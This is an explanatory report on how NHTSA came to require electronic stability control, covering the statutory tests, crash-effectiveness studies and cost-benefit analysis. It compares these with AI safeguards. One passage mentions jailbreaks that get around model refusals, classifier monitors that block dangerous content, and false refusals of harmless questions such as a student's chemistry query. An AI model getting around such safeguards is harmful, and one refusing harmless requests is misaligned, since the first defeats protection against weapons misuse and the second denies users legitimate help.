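# Requiring Safety Technology That Already Exists: What Car Safety Rules Needed and Whether AI Safeguards Can Meet the Same Tests

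## What it means to require a safety technology that already exists

Electronic stability control (ESC) automatically brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning or running wide in a turn. In April 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, required it on new cars, vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds. Carmakers had developed ESC and were already selling it. About 29 percent of these vehicles had it in model year 2006, and manufacturers planned to reach 71 percent by model year 2011, according to the published text of the rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). The rule required 100 percent by model year 2012, in yearly steps starting in September 2008. When NHTSA issued it, crash studies in the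 United States, Europe and Japan had already found that ESC sharply reduced single-vehicle crashes.

Regulators often have to decide whether a safety device that only some manufacturers fit is ready to become compulsory. The same decision now arises for AI safeguards, which are technical measures built into or around an AI system to prevent a specified harm. The US has been making such decisions about vehicles since 1966, with some bad results as well as good ones, and has kept a detailed public record of the reasoning.

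### How stability control works

In everyday driving, a car turns in proportion to the steering wheel. On dry pavement this holds up to a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity. Beyond that point the tyres approach the limit of their grip, the car responds later and differently, and the driver's usual habits become wrong. Either the rear slides and the car spins (oversteer), or the front slides and the car runs towards the outside of the bend (understeer). An expert can sometimes stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but NHTSA thought an average driver in a panic was unlikely to manage it.

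ESC detects the slide by comparing where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. Its sensors measure the steering angle, the speed, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading rotates. NHTSA gives the example of a car following a large circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes ten seconds to go halfway round, its heading changes by 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second. Driving the same circle twice as fast doubles the yaw rate to 36 degrees per second and quadruples the sideways acceleration.

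A car moving at speed *v* with sideways acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. If it is holding its path, it should rotate at *v* divided by that radius, or *a*/*v* radians per second. The computer continually calculates this yaw rate and compares it with the measured one. When the two diverge, the driver is starting to lose control, possibly before he or she can feel it.

ESC makes the correction by braking a single wheel, which turns the car towards that side. Suppose a driver enters a left-hand bend too fast. If the rear starts to slide, ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel, which swings the nose back to the right and stops the spin. If the front slides instead, it brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the bend. It also cuts engine power and, if necessary, applies the other brakes. Steering has little effect on a tyre that is already near its limit, but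 braking one wheel still turns the car, so ESC can make corrections that even an expert driver cannot. The driver only has to keep steering in the intended direction.

Electronic stability control (ESC) cannot create grip. A car going much too fast for a bend will still drift off the road, though without spinning, and ESC does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep. It addresses only loss of control, which later made its effect much easier to look for in crash records.

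### The legal test for a vehicle standard

NHTSA could require ESC only through a rule that met three legal criteria. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now in the U.S. Code's *Standards* section, requires every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), a binding rule for new vehicles, to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms.

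"Practicable" covers much more than engineering. *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (Jones, 1988), a memorandum by NHTSA's then chief counsel, summarises how Congress and the courts had interpreted the word. The agency has to consider whether manufacturers have the technical ability to comply, what compliance will cost and how much time they need. In 1972 a court faulted a standard for retreaded tyres because NHTSA had not properly studied whether the industry could meet it or might be driven out of business by trying. Public acceptance counts too, since a device protects nobody if motorists refuse to use it. For example, in the early 1970s many carmakers met an interim rule with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the front occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

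Whether a technology meets the need for safety is a question of evidence. During the ESC rulemaking, safety groups asked NHTSA to also require roll stability control, which senses when a car's body is leaning and brakes to keep it from tipping over. The first vehicle to have it was a 2003 Volvo that sold in small numbers, and there was hardly any crash record to examine. NHTSA could not tell whether the feature added any safety, so it could not find that the feature met the need for safety. It declined to require roll stability control but left manufacturers free to install it.

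The third criterion's precise meaning comes from the early fight over airbags. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted most of NHTSA's case for requiring automatic crash protection. But it rejected the crash-test dummy because the specifications allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces recorded in the head. The court held that a test is objective if it gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and if compliance depends on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

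This strictness follows from the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and face penalties if they are wrong. The government does not approve car models before they go on sale, as Owens notes in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, an essay from his time as NHTSA's deputy administrator. A company therefore needs to know that its own test result will match the agency's.

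### From proposal to court review

A standard often begins with an instruction from Congress. In 2005 Congress ordered a rule to reduce rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies", with a proposal due by October 2006 and a final rule by April 2009. It left the choice of technology to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was already studying electronic stability control (ESC) and published its proposal in September 2006.

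Anyone may comment on a proposal. Carmakers, parts suppliers and safety organisations did so, along with eight private individuals, some of whom objected to a computer taking control from the driver. NHTSA answered the comments in the final rule and made several changes in response. It had proposed that 30 percent of each manufacturer's vehicles comply in the first year. It raised that to 55 percent after studying the production plans of six companies that together built about 87 percent of new light vehicles. It added the ability to cut engine power to the definition of ESC, because most of the vehicles in its crash study had that feature. It also gave manufacturers until the end of the phase-in to standardise their dashboard symbols. The process was very fast, taking seven months from proposal to final rule.

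Anyone unhappy with a final rule can petition the agency to reconsider, and can then go to court. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which FindLaw reproduces. Two years earlier, NHTSA had cancelled a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags, reasoning that carmakers planned to comply by installing belts that people could detach. Courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", but they do not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. The agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. NHTSA failed this test because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also accepted that an agency may reasonably decline to issue a standard when it is unsure that a device works. Serious uncertainty could even justify withdrawing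 a standard, if the record supports that decision and the agency explains it, but just citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

### Codifying practice and forcing technology

Carmakers had little reason to challenge the ESC rule in court. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of US vehicle regulation, treats the rule as the model case of codifying industry practice, which means requiring roughly what the better products already do. NHTSA took its definition of ESC from an engineering society's document and based its driving test on the performance of current cars, and 98 percent of existing systems met the technical standards. A technology-forcing rule requires more than most or all current products can do, so industry has to develop the technology. The 1970 airbag rule was technology-forcing because the agency set deadlines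 only a few years away for a device still in the last stages of development.

Both kinds are lawful. In the Chrysler case, manufacturers argued that NHTSA could require only technology that was ready to install, and the Sixth Circuit disagreed. On the manufacturers' reading, the agency could not require an improvement until carmakers had volunteered it, and Congress had passed the Act to end that situation. Under the limits the court set, a standard may not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

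In practice, whether a rule requires only existing technology is a matter of degree. Even the ESC rule excluded some systems already on the market because they could brake only two wheels. But the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the rule would merely ratify the status quo, and wanted NHTSA to push for more advanced features. NHTSA replied that only the basic system had a proven record, and that more people would die if it waited for data on the rest.

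Another criticism comes from Mashaw and Harfst, who estimate from sales trends that carmakers would have fitted ESC to every light vehicle some time between 2012 and 2015 without a rule. If so, the rule brought universal fitting forward by three years at most. This is a projection, and the manufacturers' detailed plans remain confidential. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), however, reports that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or rear-view cameras during the period when the agency encouraged them through consumer ratings alone. The remaining 30 percent might have followed eventually, but buyers of cheaper cars were probably the ones left waiting, because new safety equipment usually appears on expensive cars first.

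Those ratings come from the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), in which NHTSA publishes scores and recommends features without requiring any of them. Voluntary pledges are another alternative to a rule. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. AEB senses an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not brake, or does not brake hard enough. About 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had such a system. But the pledge covered only low speeds, so it gave buyers no assurance that AEB would work in crashes above 25 miles per hour, where NHTSA found that the great majority of deaths and injuries happen.

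A process requirement, unlike all of these, is a duty to test, document or report. It does not specify which safeguard a company must install, or whether it must install one. The ESC rule includes a small example, a duty to give NHTSA, on request, technical documents showing how the system deals with understeer. That duty supports a requirement to install the equipment, but a process requirement can also stand alone. A company can then comply fully without changing its product.

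### Four questions, and the AI safeguards to put them to

For a technology that already exists, the statutory criteria amount to four questions. Does it work in use? What does it cost for the harm it prevents? Is it mature, meaning that it is reliable, suppliers can provide it and people already use it? Can a regulator test whether a product complies? Answering the first requires field evidence, from ordinary use rather than a test track. Cost and maturity are both part of practicability, and the last question is the requirement of objectivity.

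The importance of maturity is open to dispute. Owens wrote that "regulations must necessarily follow technological maturity", because nobody can write a repeatable test or know whether a device helps while its design is still changing. He cited the early airbags, which killed or seriously injured people who sat too close to them. His view is hard to dismiss as a lesson from experience, but it overstates the legal requirement, since the courts have let NHTSA require technology that was still in development.

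Three groups of AI safeguards are developed enough for the questions to make sense, and legislators have already begun to require some of them. The first is the classifier safeguard against help with weapons. AI developers train their models to refuse requests for help with making biological or chemical weapons, but users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around those refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a second line of defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a separate model monitors what goes into and comes out of the main model, and blocks content it classifies as dangerous. Like ESC, this safeguard intervenes only when it detects trouble, but it also has to work against some users who are trying to defeat it. It can also block a harmless request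 by mistake, such as a student's chemistry question, which is called a false refusal.

Provenance marks show that a picture, recording or text was made by AI. Some are watermarks, patterns in the content that people do not notice but software can detect. Others are signed records, which attach data about the file's origin to the file, along with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering. Neither kind stops anyone from making a fake. They help only if the mark survives copying and editing, and if whoever receives the content checks for it.

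The last group protects chatbot users who are minors or in crisis. For minors, a service may estimate or verify the user's age, then withhold sexual content or give parents some control. For a user who writes about suicide or self-harm, it may try to detect the risk, decline to give information about methods and point the person to a crisis line. In both cases, the service must first infer the user's age or state of mind from what the user types or chooses to disclose. It will sometimes mistake an adult for a child or miss someone in distress.

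## Showing that the technology works in real use

The first of the four questions is whether a device works in real use, and carmakers can answer only part of it on a test track. They can show there that electronic stability control (ESC) keeps a car from spinning, but not how it performs with owners who may be drunk or tired, or may start taking bends faster once the car feels steadier. Field evidence includes the effects of this behavior, and for cars it comes mainly from police crash reports.

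In the early 2000s ESC was still largely a feature of luxury models. A simple comparison of crash rates from crash reports, between cars with and without ESC, would therefore have confused its effect with the effects of the car's weight, its tyres and the kind of person who buys a luxury car.

### Comparing each model with itself

In *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Dang (2007) compared each model with its own earlier version. The Lexus LS400, for example, came without ESC in model years 1997 and 1998 and with it as standard in 1999 and 2000. Dang left out the years in which ESC was optional. Analysts can read a car's model and year from the vehicle identification number, which is in most police reports, but they can't tell from it whether the buyer paid extra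 for ESC.

Counting crashes before and after the change is still not enough, because the crash files do not record how many miles each group of cars had covered, and the older cars had had more years in which to crash. Dang therefore used control crashes, which ESC could hardly have prevented, to measure how much the cars were out in traffic. In some of these, the car was standing still, reversing, parking or moving at less than 10 miles per hour. In others, a second vehicle hit it from behind, or its driver was not at fault in a collision on a dry road. She excluded not-at-fault collisions on wet roads because the police might have overlooked a loss of control.

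The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Invented example | Model years without ESC | Model years with ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 200 | 300 |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 100 | 90 |

Single-vehicle crashes have fallen by only 10 percent, from 100 to 90. But control crashes have risen by 50 percent, from 200 to 300, which suggests that the cars with ESC were driven 50 percent more. The ratio of single-vehicle crashes to control crashes is 100/200, or 0.5, without ESC and 90/300, or 0.3, with it. The estimated reduction in single-vehicle crashes from ESC is therefore 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 40 percent.

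A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose a group of cars covers *M* miles and has *s* single-vehicle crashes and *k* control crashes per mile. The police files then hold *Ms* crashes of the first kind and *Mk* of the second, and dividing one by the other gives *s*/*k*. The unknown mileage has dropped out. Writing 0 for the cars without ESC and 1 for the cars with it, the estimate is

effectiveness = 1 − (*s*₁/*k*₁) ÷ (*s*₀/*k*₀).

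If *k* is the same in both groups, this equals 1 − *s*₁/*s*₀, the fall in single-vehicle crashes per mile. That condition fails if ESC also prevents some control crashes, and the method then understates ESC's effect, as Dang points out. If ESC had prevented 30 control crashes in the invented example, there would have been 330 without it, and the true effect would be 1 − (90/330)/0.5, or about 45 percent.

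The same calculation applies to her real figures for fatal crashes of passenger cars. The models without ESC had 217 crashes in which the car ran off the road and 166 control crashes, while the models with ESC had 154 and 183. The ratio fell from 1.31 to 0.84, a reduction of 36 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 50 percent.

### The studies behind the rule

When NHTSA issued the ESC rule in April 2007, it estimated that ESC cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for passenger cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). It estimated that ESC cut rollovers in these crashes by 71 percent for passenger cars and 84 percent for SUVs. The figures came from a draft of Dang's analysis, which used police reports from seven states and the national file of fatal crashes. They exclude collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact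 Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) gives 90 percent confidence intervals of 20 to 46 percent for the 34 percent estimate and 47 to 68 percent for the 59 percent estimate.

The sample was not much like the American fleet. In the first version of the study, in 2004, Mercedes-Benz and BMW accounted for 61 percent of the cars, and Toyota and Lexus for 78 percent of the SUVs. Even the updated data contained no pickup trucks or minivans, because manufacturers had not yet fitted ESC to them. Some of the counts were also small. The 88 percent reduction in fatal rollovers among SUVs and vans was calculated from 106 rollovers without ESC and only 8 with it, compared with 153 and 95 control crashes.

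NHTSA made some allowance for this when it estimated benefits. It counted any effect that was not statistically significant as zero, including an apparent fall in collisions caused by drivers of ESC-equipped cars. For light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans, it used a range from the effect measured in cars to the much larger effect measured mainly in SUVs.

Dang also checked whether a different mix of drivers could explain the result. She fitted a statistical model of fatal run-off-road crashes that accounted for the driver's sex, whether the driver was under 25, whether it was dark, the type of road and the make of car. Male and young drivers ran off the road more often, but with these factors included, the estimated reduction from ESC was still 54 percent for cars and 68 percent for light trucks. The simple comparison had given a smaller reduction for cars and 70 percent for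 light trucks.

Other researchers used different methods and found effects of a similar size. Dang summarises a 2004 study by Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Farmer also compared models before and after ESC became standard, but he calculated crashes per vehicle and used no control crashes. He found 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 56 percent fewer fatal ones, for cars and SUVs together. Swedish researchers used rear-end collisions on dry roads as their control group and found that ESC reduced injury crashes by 32 percent on wet roads and 38 percent on ice and snow, compared with 22 percent overall. ESC corrects skids, so it should help most on slippery roads, and this pattern makes it more likely that ESC itself caused the reductions.

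Farmer was also one of two outside experts who reviewed Dang's draft. He recommended dropping the 2003 and 2004 Toyota 4Runner because a redesign for 2003 had made it harder to tip over, with or without ESC, and Dang did so. Her final report came out in July 2007, three months after the rule. It estimated that ESC reduced all police-reported single-vehicle crashes by 26 percent for cars and 48 percent for light trucks, both lower than in the draft. The estimated reduction in rollovers barely changed for light trucks and fell from 71 to 64 percent for cars. The figures behind NHTSA's rule were therefore somewhat too high by the agency's own later estimates, but those estimates still showed a large effect.

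### What later evaluations found

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, applied Dang's method to far more data, covering 59 car models and 54 light-truck models, including ordinary cars and pickups. He used at most three model years on either side of the change to ESC, to limit other differences between the vehicles. His data included 353 fatal rollovers of cars without ESC and 98 with it, compared with 36 and 12 in Dang's.

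The extra data also let Kahane separate the effect of ESC from that of side curtain airbags designed for rollovers, which many light trucks gained at about the same time. He removed one car model and 19 light-truck models from the rollover analysis because they got both at once. He found that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for light trucks.

In the most recent evaluation, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) moved from fatal crashes to a national sample of all police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. She compared 136 models before and after they gained ESC, and estimated that it lowered the risk of a crash that begins with a rollover by 48 percent. Her figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because she used a different statistical model and did not sort drivers by fault.

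| Estimate | Crashes counted | Reduction in single-vehicle crashes, cars / light trucks | Reduction in rollovers, cars / light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, for the 2007 rule | All police-reported | 34% / 59% | 71% / 84% |
| NHTSA, for the 2007 rule | Fatal | 35% / 67% | 69% / 88% |
| Dang, final report | All police-reported | 26% / 48% | 64% / 85% |
| Dang, final report | Fatal | 36% / 63% | 70% / 88% |
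| Kahane | Fatal | 38% / 56% | 60% / 74% |
| Webb | All police-reported | Not estimated | 48%, both together |

The estimated reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes of cars changed little, from 35 percent in 2007 to 38 percent in 2014. For light trucks, the estimate fell from 67 to 56 percent, probably in part because the first vehicles with ESC were expensive SUVs and the later ones were more typical. The later figure was still well within NHTSA's earlier range for light trucks, 35 to 67 percent. A 2011 evaluation credited ESC with preventing 47 percent of cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects, a figure Kahane called implausibly high and attributed to a shortage of data.

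NHTSA used Kahane's percentages to estimate how many lives ESC was saving, based on the deaths that still occurred in vehicles with ESC. If ESC prevents a share *E* of fatal single-vehicle crashes, those deaths are 1 − *E* of the number expected without it, so the lives saved equal the observed deaths multiplied by *E*/(1 − *E*). In 2012, 734 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with ESC, which gives 734 × 0.378/0.622, or 446 lives saved. For light trucks, 551 deaths imply 698 lives saved. The combined total of 1,144 is the headline figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) saved an estimated 1,144 lives* (2014).

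That figure is projected from the effectiveness estimate, so it is not independent evidence for it. It is conservative in leaving out collisions between vehicles, where Kahane also found a benefit. But it covers every vehicle with ESC as standard, including the many whose makers had fitted it before any rule applied, so the rule itself saved fewer lives than the figure shows.

### Why track results are not enough: antilock brakes

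NHTSA's impact analysis also describes two studies in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. In the first, 120 people each faced three emergencies on dry pavement: a vehicle pulling out from the right, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden side wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 trials without ESC and in 6 of 180 with it, a reduction of 88 percent. In the second study, on simulated wet pavement, the gap was wider, with loss of control at 38 percent without ESC and 2 percent with it, but the number of crashes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

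Antilock brakes (ABS) had already shown how much results on a test track can differ from results in real use. ABS automatically releases and reapplies the brakes so that the wheels do not lock. On test tracks it usually shortened stops on wet pavement, and it let drivers steer while braking hard. Carmakers fitted it to millions of cars from the late 1980s, and safety researchers expected fewer crashes.

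The crash and insurance records were disappointing. In the mid-1990s, US insurers found that models that had gained ABS did not have fewer claims, and the claims did not cost less. IIHS researchers then found that cars with ABS were more likely than their predecessors to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, especially single-vehicle crashes, though the difference faded in later years. In a long-term evaluation published in 2009, NHTSA estimated that the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fatal collisions between cars and pedestrians had fallen by 13 percent, but fatal run-off-road crashes of cars had risen by 9 percent. ABS did reduce cars' overall involvement in non-fatal crashes by about 6 percent.

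Researchers have proposed several explanations. Many drivers had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which defeats ABS, and others eased off when they felt the pedal pulsing. Another possibility is that drivers steered too sharply in a panic. A car with locked wheels slides more or less straight ahead however the driver steers, but a car with ABS still responds to the steering and may leave the road. Panicked steering would explain the rise in run-off-road crashes better than pumping does.

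Drivers may also have responded to the extra safety by driving faster. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with ABS had about as many accidents as cabs without it, and observers who rode along noted that the ABS drivers cornered more sharply. Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026) cites their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, which found that riskier driving appeared to offset the technical benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. No single explanation is generally accepted, and more than one may be true.

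NHTSA required ABS on medium and heavy vehicles in 1995 but shelved a requirement for cars the following year. Cars still ended up with ABS, because ESC uses the same equipment to brake individual wheels. NHTSA's analysis of the ESC rule assumed that any car without ABS would need to add both.

The history of ABS also casts doubt on NHTSA's assumption that safety equipment is unlikely to do harm. Dang explains that the agency usually accepts a weaker standard of statistical significance for such equipment because of this assumption. The main findings on ESC easily meet the stricter standard, but the estimated fall in fatal collisions caused by light-truck drivers was significant only by the weaker one.

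### A feature without enough data

The demand for crash evidence also kept roll stability control out of the ESC rule, although the engineering was plausible. When a tall vehicle is about to tip over, the system brakes one or both front wheels very hard. The front tyres then lose most of their sideways grip, so the vehicle's path straightens and the force tipping it falls away.

NHTSA explains that ordinary ESC returns a vehicle to the path the driver wants, whereas roll stability control takes it off that path to keep it upright. The drawback is that a vehicle that would have rolled over on the road might instead run off it. The agency expected a well-designed system to do more good than harm, because it would act only when a rollover was nearly certain. But that judgment depends on how often each kind of accident happens, which neither engineering alone nor the crash statistics then available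 could settle. NHTSA undertook to keep monitoring the feature.

The evidence was better for the rule's exclusion of two-wheel ESC systems. Early systems on most General Motors cars were of this kind and could brake only the front wheels. Dang found that two-wheel systems reduced run-off-road crashes by 33 percent and four-wheel systems by 48 percent, a statistically significant difference. Two-wheel systems appeared more effective in the data on fatal crashes alone, but those data included only 16 run-off-road crashes of cars with two-wheel systems, and Dang gave more weight to the larger sample.

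### Do crash records confuse safe cars with safe drivers?

Maheshri and Winston, economists at the University of Houston and the Brookings Institution, reject most research that relies on police crash reports, for two main reasons. First, the reports cover only crashes that happened, so they leave out the ones a device prevented. Second, people choose their cars and their driving habits together. A cautious driver may buy a safer car and also drive it more carefully, which leads researchers to credit the car with the effect of the careful driving.

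Maheshri and Winston's main example is seat belts. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. A study of crashed vehicles can estimate the chance that a crash is fatal, but it misses any effect that belts, or the sort of people who wear them, have on the chance of crashing. Maheshri and Winston report that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent according to crash tests and studies of individual crashes, but by nearer 10 percent according to studies that compare death rates across whole states as seat belt laws took effect. They concede that these studies do not all estimate the same quantity, but they think the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

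The first complaint has less force against the ESC studies. Belts work once a crash has begun, whereas ESC is supposed to prevent the crash, which is the effect Dang and Kahane measured. Prevented crashes are not reported, but they show up as fewer single-vehicle crashes than expected from the number of control crashes. Farmer avoided the problem by dividing crashes by the number of vehicles, including those that never crashed, and his estimates were no smaller.

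The second complaint is more serious because it concerns an assumption the control-crash method depends on. Maheshri and Winston argue that drivers who are not at fault in a crash are not a random sample of people on the road, since a skilful driver also avoids collisions that would have been someone else's fault. If buyers of the ESC version were more skilful, the rate of control crashes would differ between the two groups.

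That would not necessarily make ESC look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ESC does nothing, but buyers of the later version have 20 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile because they are better drivers. If they also have 20 percent fewer control crashes, the two differences cancel and the method correctly finds no effect. If they have only 5 percent fewer control crashes, the method wrongly attributes to ESC a reduction in single-vehicle crashes of 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16 percent. The bias depends on how much more the buyers' skill protects them from running off the road than from other people's mistakes.

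The before-and-after design leaves limited room for such differences. Dang and Kahane compared people who bought a model shortly before ESC became standard with people who bought the same model shortly afterwards. They excluded the years when ESC was optional, which removed the buyers who had chosen to pay for it. The cars without ESC were still older, and might have passed to younger or poorer second owners. Dang tested vehicle age and found no significant effect. University of Michigan researchers repeated their own analysis using only vehicles up to three years old, and the large reductions remained.

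If the later buyers were simply more careful, they should also have hit fewer pedestrians. But Kahane found no significant change in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, and his combined estimate for cars and light trucks was a rise of about 5 percent. The benefit appeared mainly in crashes that begin with a loss of control, as one would expect if the device was responsible.

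Apart from which cars people chose, ESC might have changed how they drove. If it made them drive faster into bends, the crash records would already include any extra crashes, so the measured effect would account for them. If it made them more reckless in general, they should have been at fault in more collisions, but Kahane found 16 percent fewer at-fault collisions for both cars and light trucks. Webb's study is weaker on this point because she adjusted for travel speed, which hides some of the harm if drivers with ESC do go faster.

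Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), in *AI at the Wheel*, used a design similar to NHTSA's to study driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). They took Texas police reports from 2010 to 2018 and compared versions of the same models before and after the features became available. Their conclusion that crashes fell by more than half depends on the assumption that buyers did not choose the more expensive version just to get those features. NHTSA's studies of ESC need a similar assumption. The main difference is that Maheshri and colleagues used no control crashes and instead adjusted statistically for each model, trim level and year.

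The objection therefore matters more for some of the ESC findings than for others. Kahane estimated that fatal rollovers of light trucks fell by 74 percent with ESC. Selection alone could explain that only if people who bought a pickup or SUV just after ESC became standard were about a quarter as likely to roll over as people who had bought the same model up to three years earlier, but just as likely to be in a control crash, which is very hard to believe. However, a modest difference between the two groups of buyers could account for all of the 16 percent fall in at-fault collisions.

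## Weighing the cost against the harm prevented

A device that prevents crashes can still cost more than it is worth, and the practicability test requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to consider cost. In its impact analysis for the 2007 rule on electronic stability control (ESC), NHTSA estimated that ESC would add $111 to the price of a vehicle with antilock brakes and $479 to one that needed both. It expected the rule to prevent 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year once every light vehicle on the road had ESC.

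### What the ESC rule would cost

A contractor took apart the systems in ten models and priced the parts, adding a markup for fixed costs and for manufacturers' and dealers' profits. Of the $111 for ESC, $60 was for the sensors that measure yaw rate and sideways acceleration, and $28 was for the steering sensor. The rest paid for a more capable control unit, wiring and a warning light. ABS cost more, at $368, because it includes the wheel-speed sensors and hydraulic unit that ESC also uses. The estimates were rough because some manufacturers had listed every part of the brake system down to the nuts and bolts, while others had listed only the expensive new items, so NHTSA had to compile a consistent list itself.

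The total depended on what carmakers were going to do anyway. NHTSA used the plans that carmakers submitted in the summer of 2006 to make the following projections for model year 2011.

| Equipment planned for 2011 | Cars | Light trucks | Cost of meeting the rule, per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS and ESC | 65% | 77% | $0 |
| ABS only | 21% | 22% | $111 |
| Neither | 14% | 1% | $479 |

With sales of 8 million cars a year, 1.68 million would need ESC alone and 1.12 million would need both ESC and ABS, at a cost of about $722 million. The 9 million light trucks would add $263 million. The total of $985 million averages $58 per new vehicle, but most buyers would pay nothing extra, while the 7 percent of vehicles lacking both systems would account for almost 60 percent of the cost. Nearly half of the $985 million would be for ABS.

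### From total cost to cost per life

Dividing $985 million by the number of deaths prevented gives $0.39 million to $0.64 million per life. NHTSA reported a lower figure, $0.18 million to $0.33 million per equivalent life saved, because it also accounted for injuries, the timing of the benefits and the savings from fewer crashes.

An equivalent life saved is a unit that adds prevented injuries to prevented deaths by counting each injury as a fraction of a life. NHTSA calculated the fraction by dividing the cost of the injury, including lost quality of life, by the cost of a death, which it put at $3.75 million. A minor injury cost about $11,700, so it took more than 300 of them to equal one death. The low estimate of the rule's benefits works out like this:

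| Severity | Number prevented per year | Fraction of a life | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 37,698 | 0.003 | 118 |
| Moderate injury | 5,262 | 0.046 | 241 |
| Serious injury | 2,602 | 0.092 | 238 |
| Severe injury | 1,024 | 0.215 | 220 |
| Critical injury | 310 | 0.712 | 221 |
| Death | 1,547 | 1 | 1,547 |
| Total | | | 2,585 |

The next adjustment, discounting, makes the rule look more expensive. A buyer pays for ESC at once, but the crashes it prevents are spread over the decades the vehicle may last. Economists value later benefits less than immediate ones. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life saved ten years from now counts as about three quarters of a life saved today. NHTSA assumed that the prevented crashes would be spread in proportion to miles driven, which are highest when a vehicle is new. On that assumption, discounting at 3 percent reduces the number of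 equivalent lives saved by 17 percent for cars and 20 percent for light trucks.

Fewer crashes mean less property damage and fewer traffic jams. NHTSA valued these savings at $309 million to $436 million and subtracted them from the cost. To avoid counting them twice, it left them out of its values for injuries and deaths. It also added $27 million to the cost for extra fuel, because the average car would gain about two pounds and burn 2.6 more gallons over its lifetime.

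| Cost per life after each step | Low estimate of benefits | High estimate of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $985 million divided by deaths prevented | $0.64 million | $0.39 million |
| Injuries included | $0.38 million | $0.25 million |
| Benefits discounted at 3 percent | $0.46 million | $0.31 million |
| Savings subtracted and fuel added | $0.33 million | $0.18 million |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, which federal guidance also tells agencies to try, the range is $0.26 million to $0.45 million. All these figures are far below the $3.75 million value NHTSA placed on a life. Valuing the equivalent lives at that amount and subtracting the costs leaves a net benefit of $5.6 billion to $11.4 billion a year.

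The margin was so wide that the crash estimates did not have to be very accurate. On NHTSA's least favourable assumptions, the benefits would still have covered the cost if ESC had prevented only about 15 percent of the harm it was expected to prevent. The later crash studies lowered some of the estimates, but not nearly enough to change the decision.

NHTSA also considered limiting the rule to light trucks, in which ESC had proved more effective. But the cost for cars alone was only $0.38 million per equivalent life saved at the 3 percent discount rate, and a rule without them would have saved 945 fewer lives a year. Allowing the two-wheel systems that General Motors had used would have saved about $10 a vehicle, based on the one pair of systems the contractor compared.

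### Why the baseline matters

NHTSA estimated that ESC would eventually save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year in all the vehicles that had it, but it credited the rule with little more than a quarter of them. This was because carmakers already planned to put ESC in 71 percent of new vehicles, and the owners of those vehicles would have paid for it and benefited from it anyway. NHTSA used this as its baseline, the situation expected without a rule, and counted only the costs and benefits of going from 71 percent to 100.

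A higher baseline of voluntary adoption reduces both the rule's total cost and its total benefit, so the cost per life saved changes much less. If carmakers had planned to reach 90 percent, the rule would have cost roughly a third as much and saved roughly a third as many lives. Voluntary adoption therefore reduces how much a rule can achieve without making it poor value.

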